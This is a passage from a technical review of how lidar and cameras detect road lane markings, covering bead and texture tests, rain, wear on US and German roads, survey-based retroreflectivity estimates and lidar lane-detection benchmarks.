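Texture can also be a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues recount that in the earlier comparison of the two marking types, the lidar sat only 0.6 metres above the ground and received fewer points from the structured marking. They suggest that the marking's bumps, up to 4 millimetres high, hid some of the beads from the laser. This is plausible because, at 16 metres, a 4-millimetre bump casts a laser shadow about 11 centimetres long for a sensor at 0.6 metres, but less than 4 centimetres for one at 1.8 metres. A lidar in a car's bumper may therefore gain less from structured lines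 than one on the roof.

A later test at St. Valentin measured how heavy rain affects a camera. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, drove past flat and structured lines with an open-source driver-assistance system. They calculated contrast as the difference between the brightness of the line and that of the road, divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so the maximum is 1.

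| Condition | Contrast, flat | Contrast, structured | Detection probability, flat | Detection probability, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry road | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Day, rain at 35 mm/h | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Dusk, glare, rain at 35 mm/h | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The camera found the flat line more easily on a dry day, and the structured line more easily in daytime rain and on a wet road at night. Neither did well in rain with glare at dusk, and their contrast figures there are too close to show which was better.

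SWARCO's *Automated Driving in Wet and Rainy Conditions*, about sprinkler tests by the same university and company, mentions three lidars on the car, which would have allowed a comparison of the sensors. However, it reports only that the camera system was up to 30% more likely to detect the structured marking. Certad and colleagues also analyse only the camera.

### 3M's tape in Dresden

3M solved the water problem differently, with beads that still work when submerged. *High Performance Pavement Markings Enhancing Human, Camera and LiDAR Detection*, by Tshabangu and Nuyttens, both of 3M, describes tests at the University of Applied Sciences in Dresden. Two lidars scanned a track with 3M tape along the sides and conventional paint in the centre. The tape had a mixture of beads with refractive indices of 1.9 and 2.4, and the paint had beads with an index of 1.5. The tape returned much more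 light and could be detected from further away.

A second test compared markings when dry and when immersed in water. Beads with a refractive index of 1.7 returned the laser light only when dry, while the mixture returned it in both conditions. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that the right beads can keep a line visible to lidar under water, though anyone laying a false line could use the same tape.

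Tshabangu and Nuyttens also summarise a camera test of seven 3M-supplied markings near Versailles. One was a bead-free black tape that road crews use to hide white lines during roadworks. The camera normally missed it, as intended, but when the car faced a low sun, the glossy tape shone like a real marking and caused a false alarm. A lidar should fare better, because a smooth surface at a shallow angle reflects most of the laser light away from the sensor. The team did not test this, since it used the lidars only to remove obstacles from the camera images.

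*Empirical Evaluation of a Novel Lane Marking Type for Camera and LiDAR Lane Detection*, by Eckelmann, Trautmann and colleagues, reports a separate Dresden experiment that measured lidar detection of 3M tape. The team drove a BMW i3 around a test track of about 50 by 70 metres. The outer line was a 3M tape with an R_L of 352, and the other lines were conventional markings with an R_L of 50. The car had a 64-beam Ouster lidar mounted at a height of 1.8 metres and a greyscale camera of 640 by 480 pixels facing through the windscreen.

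On the tape, the lidar method failed in 7.9% of frames and the camera method in 22.7%. The lidar followed the line for up to 31 metres and the camera for up to 16. These results do not show whether the tape helped the lidar, because Eckelmann and colleagues scored only the camera on the conventional lines. The camera's failure rate there was nearly the same, at 22.3%, which they attribute to the road surface already being dark.

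The comparison between sensors is also weaker than it looks. The camera had low resolution, sat lower than the lidar and often lost the line in tight curves. A nearby crash barrier caused further errors. The lidar had difficulty in one part of the track, where its intensity threshold picked up other retroreflective objects.

The test also had a generous tolerance, counting a frame as a failure only if the method found no line or placed it more than 1.5 metres from its surveyed position on average. The RAV4 in the middle of a highway lane had 0.735 metres to spare on each side, so an error that counted as a success in Dresden could put such a car out of its lane. The average lidar error was 0.76 metres, though part of that came from uncertainty about the car's own position. A cross-check would need to be much more accurate to detect that an attacker had shifted a line by half a metre.

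### Do better beads still help in the rain?

Two published accounts of the wind tunnel results conflict. SWARCO announced in January 2021 that lidar detection dropped by up to 96% in wet conditions and that "here, too" its premium beads gave markedly better results. In their journal abstract, published that December, Burghardt and colleagues report that premium beads improved camera contrast in rain and fog but that there was "no such correlation with LiDAR intensity". The journal version deserves more weight because it separates the two sensors and because Burghardt, a SWARCO employee, had no commercial reason to report that the company's beads did not help lidar.

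According to the article's highlights, highly retroreflective markings performed best in moist conditions. This need not contradict the abstract, since the white tape also performed well and a marking can have a high R_L without premium beads. Water also made the materials more alike, with SWARCO reporting R_L values from 59 to 648 when the markings were dry but only 35 to 120 when they were wet. With eight materials and such a narrow range, differences in colour and texture could easily hide a real benefit from better beads.

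Water depth probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. In a SWARCO article republished by the transport network ERTICO, Friedrich Wiesinger, head of product development at the company's road-marking division, says that a lidar can detect a marking as long as its beads stick out of the water. In light rain, many beads still do, which would explain why SWARCO's premium beads kept their lead on the same base material.

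Those beads lose most of their advantage under water. A premium bead with an index of 1.65 focuses light about 1.6 radii behind itself in water, compared with half a radius for a standard bead in air. For a bead with an index of 1.9, the distance in water is only about 0.7 radii, so 3M's immersion result is expected.

Researchers also disagree about whether texture or bead quality matters more. Zhao and colleagues read the earlier tests as showing that reliable detection requires structured markings that drain water. Wiesinger calls bead quality a decisive factor and texture an additional advantage. SWARCO credits both in its account of the flooded crossing.

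To separate the effect of line structure from that of bead quality, researchers would need to test flat and structured lines, each with standard and with premium beads, under the same rain. The pedestrian crossing and the test-track study by Zhao and colleagues each included only the weakest and strongest of these four combinations. That suits a company selling the complete premium system, because the full package beats the basic product whichever part is responsible. 3M's comparison of its tape with ordinary paint on the Dresden track has the same weakness.

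Bead quality probably matters more than texture on a dry road. SWARCO measured a 50–100% advantage from changing only the beads, while Zhao and colleagues measured 56% from changing beads and texture together, so texture may add little when there is no water to drain. In heavy rain, texture probably matters more for beads with a refractive index of 1.5–1.7, because it determines whether they stay above the water. Neither conclusion is secure, since the tests used different sensors and settings.

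*A Comparative Analysis of the Effects of Work Zone Lane Marking Materials* (Cao, 2024) described a more neutral comparison, a Penn State University experiment that tested plain paint, beaded paint and tape, each new and worn. State road crews did the painting. The summary says that surface texture and reflectivity both influenced detection and that some materials caused difficulties, especially in bad weather, but gives no measurements.

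### From test track to public road

Controlled tests are good at showing cause. When the same car scans two lines under the same sprinkler, a difference in their returns must come mainly from the markings. This comparison is rarely possible on public roads, because the older line may also have had more traffic or poorer drainage.

Because the conditions were controlled, the tests are a poor guide to how often lidar would miss a line. Researchers chose conditions likely to expose a difference. Rain at 35 mm/h is a downpour, and a flooded crossing is even rarer on a well-drained road. To estimate a rate of missed lines from the 84% loss of intensity in the wind tunnel, we would need to know how often water covers the beads and how many roads have flat, worn or structured markings.

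The evidence also comes from very few places. Most of SWARCO's outdoor tests took place at one proving ground, and 3M's lidar tests at one university track. Artificial rain is another problem, because the lidars in the *LIBRE* chamber registered the sprinkler water as vertical pillars.

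## Markings on roads in service: wear, snowploughs and rain

On a public road, tyres, snowploughs and rain determine how often a lidar would fail to confirm a real line. The longest record of their effects comes from a highway in Michigan.

### Three years on US-23

*Longitudinal Degradation of Pavement Marking Detectability for Mobile LiDAR Sensing Technology* (2023) studied new markings that Michigan's transport department had laid on about 24 km of US-23 in each direction. Park, Sayer and colleagues drove past them one to three times a week from 2018 to 2020, covering 4,719 km in 210 drives, in a Honda Accord with an 8-beam, 905-nanometre lidar on its roof. They used only six beams because the bonnet blocked part of the lowest beam, and the highest barely reached the road.

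Intensity values from the road and its markings fell in the bottom fifth of the sensor's 0–255 scale. Dry, unmarked road returned values of about 0 to 30, with 99% of points at 27 or below. Markings mostly returned 30 to 50, so the researchers counted any point of 30 or more as paint.

Fewer than 1% of road points passed this threshold. But a 3.6-metre lane with a 15-centimetre line has 23 times as much bare road as marking, so if 1% passed, there would be almost a quarter as many false bright points as points on the line. Software can discard most of the false points because they don't form a line.

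To track wear, Park and colleagues calculated a detectability score:

$$D = \sum_{i=30}^{50} S\,(V_i - 29)\,F_i.$$

Here $V_i$ is an intensity value, $F_i$ is its frequency among the marking points, and $S$ is a scale factor of 0.5. If the frequencies are fractions that add up to 1, the score is half the average margin above 29. A score of 5 then means an average intensity of 39, and a score of 1 means 31, barely brighter than the brightest asphalt. The calculation leaves out points that have faded to 29 or below, so the score may understate the wear on a patchy line.

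The table shows how the solid lines' scores changed. Polyurea is a two-part liquid coating, and HPS-8 is a blend of thermoplastic and a hard resin. "Wet-reflective" products contain extra elements meant to work in rain. A recessed line lies in a shallow groove in the road, which protects it from plough blades and tyres.

| Solid marking | Installation | Change, 2018–2019 | Change, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
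| Polyurea, standard | Recessed | −1.12 | −0.15 |
| Polyurea, wet-reflective | Recessed | −1.19 | −0.51 |
| Polyurea, wet-reflective | On the surface | −2.49 | −0.76 |
| HPS-8, standard | Recessed | −0.84 | −1.02 |
| HPS-8, wet-reflective | Recessed | −1.41 | −0.87 |
| HPS-8, wet-reflective | On the surface | −1.14 | −1.02 |

On average, recessed polyurea lost 0.74 points a year and recessed HPS-8 lost 1.04. The groove clearly helped polyurea. Over the two years, the wet-reflective version lost 1.70 points in a groove and 3.25 on the surface. The groove made almost no difference to HPS-8, which lost 2.28 points in a groove and 2.16 on the surface. Park and colleagues write that surface lines of both materials faded faster, but the rates they quote, 0.76 and 1.02, cover only the second year. The second-year figures are also less reliable, because the team made only a few drives in 2020.

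The value for the standard HPS-8 line fell from 3.59 to 1.73. At that rate it would reach zero in less than two more years, and the line's returns would then look like the road's.

Preformed tape from 3M held a score of about 5.0 throughout, while sprayed thermoplastic fell from 4.14 to 3.10. Both materials were used for the dashed lines between lanes, so they were exposed to different traffic from the solid lines. Even so, the tape's steady score shows that a line can keep its lidar brightness through several Michigan winters.

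Results from Massachusetts are similar. Hou, Remache-Patino and Ai (2025), in *A Pavement Marking Inventory and Retroreflectivity Condition Assessment Method Using Mobile LiDAR*, describe surveys of 18 sites, each scanned three times at six-month intervals. They used lidar to estimate R_L and found that polyurea deteriorated least per year. Tape was also fairly stable, considering how bright it was when new.

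Rain was a bigger problem than wear on US-23. When the road was fully wet, Park and colleagues could not extract the markings from the lidar data, although people could still see the lines clearly. The lines and the pavement beside them returned similar intensities, even with wet-reflective products.

The researchers report no contrast figures for the wet road. Rain or snow accounted for only 6% of their data, and they did not drive in severe weather, so the failure occurred in conditions that drivers routinely encounter.

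### Real lines that a lidar would miss

The Michigan study did not measure how well a camera would detect the same lines. Biermeier and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, compared lidar with a camera on nine 100-metre segments of a German motorway. They drove each segment once in each of four conditions: day and dry, day and moist, night and dry, and night and wet. Their car had a 32-beam, 905-nanometre lidar on the roof and a camera behind the windscreen. Seven segments had white lines. The other two were work zones with yellow lines, for which they report no lidar results.

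Camera contrast uses the same formula as lidar contrast. The table shows the six flat white markings, labelled D for dashed or S for solid.

| Marking | R_L | Camera contrast, dry day | Lidar contrast, dry day | Lidar contrast, wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 531 | 0.81 | 6.69 | 0.91 |
| S3 | 374 | 0.74 | 6.35 | 0.57 |
| D1 | 296 | 0.55 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| S1 | 111 | 0.76 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| D3 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
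| D2 | 38 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.01 |

D1 and D2 had almost the same camera contrast on a dry day, 0.55 and 0.54, but D1 had 28 times the lidar contrast of D2. D3 resembled D2, with a camera contrast of 0.60 and a lidar contrast of 0.14. D2 and D3 are real lane lines that a camera could use in daylight but a lidar would probably fail to confirm.

Both markings are sprayed white plastic. The white pigment had probably survived, but most of the beads had stopped working. A daytime inspection would not have revealed this, because the lowest daytime visibility value for any marking in the study was 124, and German guidelines recommend renewal only at 104. The R_L values, however, are below the US minimum of 50 for roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. *Evaluating Mobile LiDAR Intensity Data for Inventorying Durable Tape Pavement Markings* cites this minimum, along with a recommended minimum of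 100 at 70 mph.

The true lidar contrast of D2 and D3 may be even lower than the table suggests. Biermeier and colleagues marked out a strip twice as wide as each line and took the median intensity inside it. They counted points above the median as marking and points below it as road. This method produces a positive contrast even if the strip contains no line at all. Suppose all the readings vary randomly around one average, with a standard deviation of 10%. The upper half then averages about 8% above the middle and the lower half about 8% below, so the calculated contrast is

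$$\frac{1.08 - 0.92}{0.92} \approx 0.17.$$

That is about what the researchers measured for D2 and D3, so the lidar may not have registered these lines at all.

In dry daylight, 11 of the 14 white markings had a lidar contrast above 1.5, while camera contrast never exceeded 0.81. One of the three weaker markings, a structured dashed line with an R_L of 67, had a lidar contrast of 0.67. The researchers picked segments with a variety of materials and states of wear, so these counts don't give a failure rate for motorways in general.

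R_L was a good guide to lidar contrast on flat, dry lines. R squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for, was 0.96 at night and 0.94 by day. The fitted line at night was approximately

$$C = 0.014\,R_L - 0.12.$$

It predicts a lidar contrast of 1.3 for a marking with an R_L of 100, the recommended US minimum, and only 0.6 for one at the required minimum of 50. A line could therefore be legal and still stand out poorly in lidar data. This is a rough estimate from six markings, none with an R_L between 40 and 111. For the eight structured markings, R squared was only 0.51 to 0.55.

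### Light rain was enough

On the wet road, R_L no longer predicted lidar contrast. R squared fell to 0.01 for flat markings and 0.07 for structured ones. Mean lidar contrast dropped from 3.19 to 0.67 on the flat markings and from 2.00 to 0.79 on the structured ones.

The median method probably understates these losses. A random variation of 31% would produce a contrast of 0.67 even without a line, and that much variation is plausible when the returns are very weak. The readings for D2 support this suspicion, because its lidar contrast rose from 0.18 on the dry road to 1.01 on the wet one, and water should not make a worn line brighter. Noisier readings more likely caused the rise, perhaps combined with a fainter return from the asphalt.

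Light rain, about 1 mm an hour, fell during the survey, after a shower of 2 mm an hour had wetted the road. The sprinkler tests in Austria applied far more water, at 35 mm an hour. A lidar check could therefore miss many painted lines even in ordinary drizzle.

The camera performed better, at least on structured lines lit by the car's own headlights. Its mean contrast on these lines fell only from 4.87 to 3.98, compared with a fall from 4.98 to 1.16 on flat lines. So on wet roads at night with structured markings, which is a common situation, the camera provides good evidence and the lidar adds little.

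A road that was only moist did not cause this problem. Mean lidar contrast on the flat lines was 3.33 on the dry day and 3.31 on the moist one. Part of this comparison is doubtful because the published figures for D1 and S1 are identical in both conditions for every camera and lidar measure, perhaps because the researchers entered one survey twice. The other four flat lines also changed very little, so the conclusion probably holds.

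The main weakness is that all the wet-road results come from one night survey. The segments were also nearly straight, and the researchers did not test heavy rain or glare. They suggest that R_L measured on a wet surface might predict wet lidar contrast better, but they did not measure it. One co-author, Burghardt, works for SWARCO, which sells beads. The finding that worn beads make lines invisible to lidar suits the company, though the poor results on wet structured lines do not. The Michigan researchers, who work for a university and the state, also could not detect the lines on wet pavement, which makes commercial bias less of a concern.

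### Snowploughs, crack sealant and fresh paint

Brinster (2024), in *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity*, reports that paint and beads applied to the road surface typically last only one season where snow is cleared regularly. Ploughs scrape away the top of the marking, where most of the working beads sit. This is a general observation about road maintenance, and neither the Michigan nor the Indiana researchers report lidar readings from just before and just after a winter. On US-23, the score for the surface polyurea line fell about twice as much in its first year as the score for the recessed one. This is consistent with plough wear, but tyres could have contributed to the difference.

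Road authorities can buy longer-lasting markings, but they cost more. In Indiana, preformed white tape costs about $30,150 a mile, including the groove, and white paint costs about $1,425. The state had about 800 lane miles of recessed tape by May 2024. A lidar check that worked only on tape would therefore help little on most roads.

Tape can fail too. Brinster and colleagues scanned Interstate 74, where some of the tape laid late in 2022 did not stick and left empty grooves that crews later filled with paint. On a road in West Lafayette, the beads in new thermoplastic markings did not sit deep enough, and a snowplough had apparently scraped one edge. A line's age is therefore an unreliable guide to how lidar will register it.

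Repainting can also make a line worse for lidar. On a bike path in West Lafayette, the researchers measured six-year-old tape that someone had partly painted over:

| Tape | Lidar intensity, exposed | Lidar intensity, painted over |
|---|---|---|
| White, new sample | 135 | – |
| White, six years old | 100 | 54 |
| Yellow, six years old | 111 | 30 |

The exposed white tape still returned three quarters of the new sample's intensity. Where paint covered the beads, the reading fell by almost half on white tape and by nearly three quarters on yellow. All of the tape looked dull in photographs taken without a flash, and the exposed parts stood out only when a flash was used.

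Crack sealant also disturbs lidar readings of markings. In *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Markings* (2021), Mahlberg, Cheng and colleagues at Purdue University compared lidar intensity with retroreflectivity (R_L) along 70 miles of US-52 and US-41. On US-52, dark sealant ran along and partly covered the markings. Excluding US-52 raised R squared from 0.75 to 0.87 for the right edge line and from 0.50 to 0.63 for the dashed centre line. Because the Dirty Road Patch imitates crack repairs, legitimate repairs that disturb lidar readings would make a suspicious reading harder to interpret.

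### Estimating R_L from a survey vehicle

By September 2026, US road authorities must have a method for keeping markings above the minimum R_L, and many already pay for lidar surveys of their roads. If such comparisons show that intensity can stand in for R_L, the authorities can save on specialised measurements. The comparisons also matter for a lidar check because they show how well intensity tracks the condition of paint across hundreds of miles.

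The largest Indiana comparison covers 26 datasets from 528 lane miles, all collected on dry roads. Lidar intensity explained 74% to 76% of the variation in R_L. The typical error was still large, at around 240 to 260 millicandelas, partly because the data included very bright tape. Brinster and colleagues had more success with the simpler task of telling tape from paint. They averaged intensity over half-mile stretches of Interstate 74 and used a cutoff of 80 on the 0–255 scale.

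Utah's results are more precise but more specialised. In *Development and Validation of a Methodology to Estimate Retroreflectivity of Pavement Markings*, Mohammadi, Medina and Rashidi (2025) fitted separate models for different freeways and lines. Typical errors ranged from 20 to 110 millicandelas and tended to be smaller for dim lines, where replacement decisions matter most. Nearly all the lines were made of durable materials, and the researchers warn that ordinary short-lived paint would need new calibration data.

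They also trained a classifier to decide whether R_L was above or below a minimum, such as 100. For individual points, each averaged over a tenth of a mile, accuracy ranged from 67% to 97% across 20 combinations of road, line and direction. They then grouped the points into segments at least a mile long and judged each segment by the share of its points above the minimum. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 cases and ranged from 82% to 100%. Averaging evidently removes much of the error in local readings, but it is too slow for a moving car, which at 45 mph takes 8 seconds to travel even a tenth of a mile, far longer than the Dirty Road Patch needs to take effect.

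In a companion report, *Multi-Source Comprehensive Program to Assess, Monitor, and Report Retroreflectivity of Pavement Markings* (2025), Mohammadi, Medina and Rashidi added photographs taken from the survey vehicle. Image-only models classified more than 84% of lines correctly on most of the highways, and models combining images with lidar exceeded 95% in some corridors. Since a photograph does not measure retroreflection, the image models must rely on visible signs of wear that tend to accompany lost beads. Many badly worn lines will therefore show up as poor in both the images and the lidar data. D2 and D3 on the German motorway are among the harder cases, where the beads fail before the line looks worn.

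### Why surveys do better than a single sweep

A survey vehicle can scan every metre of a line from close by, but a car that uses lidar to check its camera has to assess the line some 20 to 40 metres ahead, where few points land and the returns are weaker.

The survey of Interstate 74 collected over 1.3 million marking points in 73 miles, or about 1,800 per tenth of a mile. If the points were split equally among the dashed line and the two edge lines, each line's average over that distance would use about 600 readings. By the earlier calculation, a single sweep from a fairly coarse lidar puts only five or six points on a dash 20 metres ahead. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent readings, so averaging 600 reduces it to about a twenty-fourth of the error in a single reading, while averaging five reduces it only to a little under half. Averaging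 does not remove systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated beam.

The number of sensors seems to matter less. Mahlberg and colleagues used a van with four lidars and compared intensities from the right edge line between pairs of sensors. R squared was between 0.87 and 0.98, and they concluded that one calibrated lidar would be enough. The advantage of a survey must then come mostly from combining many sweeps with precise positions. A car with a single lidar could do the same for road it has already covered, but too late to help with steering. None of these studies compares a full survey with a single forward sweep on the same road, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

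Surveyors can also wait for a dry day and process their data afterwards. The software that Mahlberg and colleagues used keeps the brightest 5% of points in each 12.8-metre block of road, removes isolated points, groups the rest into line segments and joins these segments across successive blocks. It can therefore recover a faint stretch from clearer paint on either side, including paint that a driver would not yet have reached.

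Several of the other teams gave their software the position of the line. In Michigan, a researcher selected a starting point on each marking by hand. Biermeier and colleagues outlined the lines in camera images and transferred the outlines to the lidar data. In Utah, the software searched around coordinates from the earlier R_L survey. This is reasonable for measuring how bright a known line is, but it doesn't test whether lidar can find the line. A cross-check that takes the line's position from the camera loses some of its independence.

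## Lane detection from lidar alone: datasets, methods and scores

A lidar used as a check on a camera has to find the lane lines by itself. The simplest programs pick out bright returns and fit lines through them. Researchers now mostly use neural networks, which score well on public datasets but can draw a line where the lidar got no return from paint.

### Bright points and straight lines

Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, describe a program of the simpler kind. They mounted a 64-beam Ouster lidar on a Toyota RAV4 and drove at 60 km/h on the St. Valentin proving ground and at 100 km/h on motorways near Linz and Bonn. The program processes one sweep at a time:

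1. It keeps the 30 lowest beams and discards points well above or below the road.
2. It fits a plane to the remaining points and drops any that lie more than 30 centimetres from it. The fitting method, RANSAC, tries many small random samples and keeps the plane that fits the most points.
3. It groups neighbouring points whose surfaces face almost the same way, which separates the road from kerbs and pavements.
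4. For each beam, it chooses a brightness threshold and keeps the points above it.
5. It uses RANSAC again to fit straight lines through the bright points, and rejects any line with ten points or fewer.

The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which tries each possible value $t$ and keeps the one that maximises

$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \omega_R\,\omega_M\,(\mu_R - \mu_M)^2.$$

Here $\omega_R$ and $\omega_M$ are the shares of points below and above the threshold (presumed road and presumed marking), and $\mu_R$ and $\mu_M$ are the average brightnesses of those two groups. A good threshold makes the averages very different. Each beam gets its own threshold because beams differ in calibration.

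Otsu's method returns a threshold even for a road without markings, where it splits the asphalt into darker and brighter points. Starting the search above the average brightness limits the resulting false detections, and the line fit removes bright points that don't line up.

The ten-point rule is hard to meet for dashed lines. As calculated earlier, a 6-metre dash 20 metres ahead may receive only five or six points, so it counts only if nearer dashes lie on the same line. On the motorways, the program discarded dashed centre lines because they had too few points. Certad and colleagues attribute this to the car's speed. Long gaps between the dashes may matter more, because speed hardly changes the spacing of points within a single sweep.

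The researchers ran the program on raw intensity and on reflectivity, Ouster's name for intensity corrected for distance. They scored 200 random frames from the test track and 200 from the motorways. The F1 score, introduced earlier, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real markings found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

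| Drive | Light | F1, reflectivity | F1, raw intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Low sun ahead | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Test track | Daylight | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Motorway, Linz | Daylight | 93.7% | 89.5% |
| Motorway, Bonn | Cloudy evening | 95.9% | 91.9% |

Driving into the low sun lowered the score with reflectivity by only about half a point. This is good evidence that a lidar can still find lines when glare blinds a camera, although the team did not score a camera on the same frames.

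The scores are based on individual points rather than whole lines, so a nearby solid line affects them far more than a distant dashed one. An F1 of 95% does not mean that the program found 95% of the lines. The team also tested the method in rain, but their lidar could not detect the road at all under a layer of water.

This method is useful as a cross-check mainly because an engineer can trace every reported line to more than ten bright returns at known positions. Those returns could still come from something other than road paint.

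### Learned detection from above

A neural network can use both shape and context, whereas straight-line fitting works poorly on bends and thresholding classifies each point without using its surroundings. Most lidar networks first project the points onto a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of the road. Each cell holds information such as the height and intensity of its points, and the network labels the cell as lane line or background. Lane lines keep their width and stay parallel at any distance in this view, unlike in a camera image.

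*K-Lane* (2022), by Paek, Kong and Wijaya, was the first public benchmark for lane detection from lidar alone. It has about 15,000 frames from a 64-beam lidar. Their network, LLDN-GFC, reached an F1 score of 82.1%. Lane lines are thin but run the length of the network's grid, so LLDN-GFC compares distant cells as well as neighbouring ones. A successor, RLLDN-LC, processes the grid row by row, then refines each line using its relation to the others. It scored 82.7% with about 30% less computation. Later work uses both networks as baselines.

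*Advancements in 3D Lane Detection Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhao, Heng and colleagues, 2023) extended lane detection to the whole area around the car. Its dataset, LiSV-3DLane, contains 20,025 frames from 1,003 drives in cities and on highways. This Zhao group is not the one from the Austrian test track.

The LiLaDet network takes in a grid of 4-centimetre cells but marks lines on a coarser grid, whose cells are 32 centimetres wide, more than twice the width of a typical line. A second branch therefore uses the three-dimensional points around each proposed line to correct its position. In the forward view, the average distance between detected and labelled lines was 15.8 centimetres, compared with 23.5 for LLDN-GFC.

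LiLaDet also estimates how reliable each detected point is, because turn arrows have much the same intensity as lane lines. A point correctly identified as road paint may therefore not lie on a lane boundary.

The Waymo Open Dataset labels individual lidar returns. It contains about 230,000 lidar frames and has 23 classes, including "lane marker" (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025, *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection*). A point can have this label only if a pulse came back from that spot, so the label is closer to physical evidence than a curve drawn along the lane.

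Their dataset, Pandar128, includes both labelled lidar returns and drawn lane lines. It has 29 one-minute drives in Germany, 24 of them on motorways and five in rain.

| Dataset | Lidar beams | Lidar frames | View | Conditions | What the labels mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lane | 64 | 15,382 | Ahead | Day, night | Cells of a flat top-down grid |
| LiSV-3DLane | 128 | 20,025 | All round | Day, night, rain | Points along each line, extended to smooth curves |
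| Waymo Open Dataset | 64 | About 230,000 in all | All round | Day, night, rain, snow, fog | Individual returns |
| Pandar128 | 128 | About 34,800 | All round | Day, rain | Individual returns and lines through a few points |

In the Pandar128 paper, Beránek and colleagues list LiSV-3DLane as a 64-beam dataset without rain, but Zhao and colleagues describe a 128-beam sensor and some drives in rain. Beránek and colleagues also give two totals for their own camera images, 52,200 and 46,802. The smaller total is more plausible because the camera ran at half its normal rate in rain.

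### Pandar128's method and its scores

SimpleLidarLane, the baseline method for Pandar128, combines a neural network with older line-fitting techniques. It projects the lidar returns from the 40 metres ahead and 15 metres to either side onto a grid of 5-centimetre cells. A U-Net, a common image-labelling network, marks each cell as white line, yellow line or background. The program then rescales the grid to help separate the lines, groups nearby marked cells into clusters, and fits a line through each cluster with RANSAC.

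The paper describes the rescaling as stretching the grid forwards and compressing it sideways. That would bring neighbouring lines closer together, so the authors probably meant the reverse. Because the steps are separate, an engineer can see whether a wrong line came from mislabelled cells, merged clusters or a poor fit.

The main score compares the sideways positions of the detected and labelled lines. A labelled point counts as correctly detected if the detected line is less than 0.2 metres away at the same distance ahead. If the detected line is further away or does not reach that far, the point counts as missed. Likewise, a point on the detected line counts as a false detection if the labelled line is not within 0.2 metres at the same distance ahead.

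This rule is strict enough for a cross-check that must detect a half-metre shift in a line, but the 1.5-metre tolerance in the Dresden test is too loose.

Beránek and colleagues also scored the same output in two other ways. They compared the cells the network marked with the labelled cells, and they drew the fitted and labelled lines back onto the grid and compared the cells those lines covered.

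| Test sequence | F1, marked cells | F1, fitted lines drawn on the grid | F1, 0.2 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0208_105703_008 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0208_105703_012 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0208_105703_016 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0307_160641_111 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 1019_114352_021 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 1110_131951_005 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

(The paper's text gives the average under the 0.2-metre rule as 80.95%, but that is the average for fitted lines drawn on the grid. The correct figure is 84.9%.)

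Four sequences scored above 0.9, but one scored only 0.59, so the average greatly overstates how well the method works on that road. Each test sequence has at least one difficulty, such as rain, traffic or roadworks, but the paper does not list them by sequence, so none of these scores can be taken as a measure of performance in rain.

Beránek and colleagues report that the method follows lines for up to 40 metres, the far edge of its grid, but only up to 25 metres in bad weather. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 25 metres in about 1.2 seconds.

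### Why an F1 of 95% may be no better than one of 75%

The three columns in the Pandar128 table differ by up to 19 points on the same sequence, although the network's output is identical, because the scoring rules differ. For example, a line 15 centimetres wide covers three 5-centimetre cells. If a program places it one cell too far left, two of its three cells overlap the label, and the cell-based F1 is 0.67. Under the 0.2-metre rule, the same line scores 1.

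Certad and colleagues' score comes from counting points, K-Lane's from counting grid cells, and LiLaDet's from matching whole lines. The roads, the distances and the choice of lines to label also differ. LiLaDet's 74.2% on the forward view of LiSV-3DLane therefore does not show that it is worse than the threshold program, which scored 95.5%.

Two groups tested LLDN-GFC on K-Lane and got different scores. Its developers report 82.1%, while Zhao and colleagues, who divided the frames differently and used a line-based measure, report 77.2%. Under the same rules, Zhao and colleagues report 79.4% for LiLaDet. Changing the test therefore moved LLDN-GFC's score by almost five points, more than twice the difference between the two networks.

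F1 also doesn't show the balance between precision and recall, which matters for a cross-check. In the forward view of LiSV-3DLane, LiLaDet had a recall of 85.2% but a precision of 65.8%, so about a third of its detections were wrong by the test's standard. If each of these caused a warning, drivers would soon ignore the system.

The camera networks in the same comparison did much worse on LiSV-3DLane, with F1 scores of 29% to 42%. This is weak evidence about cameras in general, because the comparison required 3D positions and several of the networks assume a flat road. On K-Lane, the two camera networks found fewer than a third of the lines, but their precision of 78% to 82% was higher than LiLaDet's 72.8%.

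### Darkness, bends and hidden lines

Scores are easier to compare within one dataset than across datasets. *K-Lane* reports scores separately by lighting, road shape and occlusion (the number of lane lines that other vehicles or objects hide from the sensor).

| Frames | F1, LLDN-GFC | F1, RLLDN-LC |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Night | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| Curves | 78.1% | 76.2% |
| No hidden lines | 83.0% | 83.4% |
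| Two hidden lines | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| Four to six hidden lines | 75.9% | 79.2% |

Day and night scores are practically the same. Curves are harder, and the newer network does worse on them.

More surprisingly, RLLDN-LC lost only about four points when four to six lines were hidden. A laser pulse can't pass through a van, so if the labels include the hidden stretches, as these classes imply, the networks must have inferred much of their position from visible paint, neighbouring lines or the shape of the road. This inference is useful for driving, since a lane continues behind a van, but it also means that a network can score highly on lines it did not observe.

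### Observed lines and inferred lines

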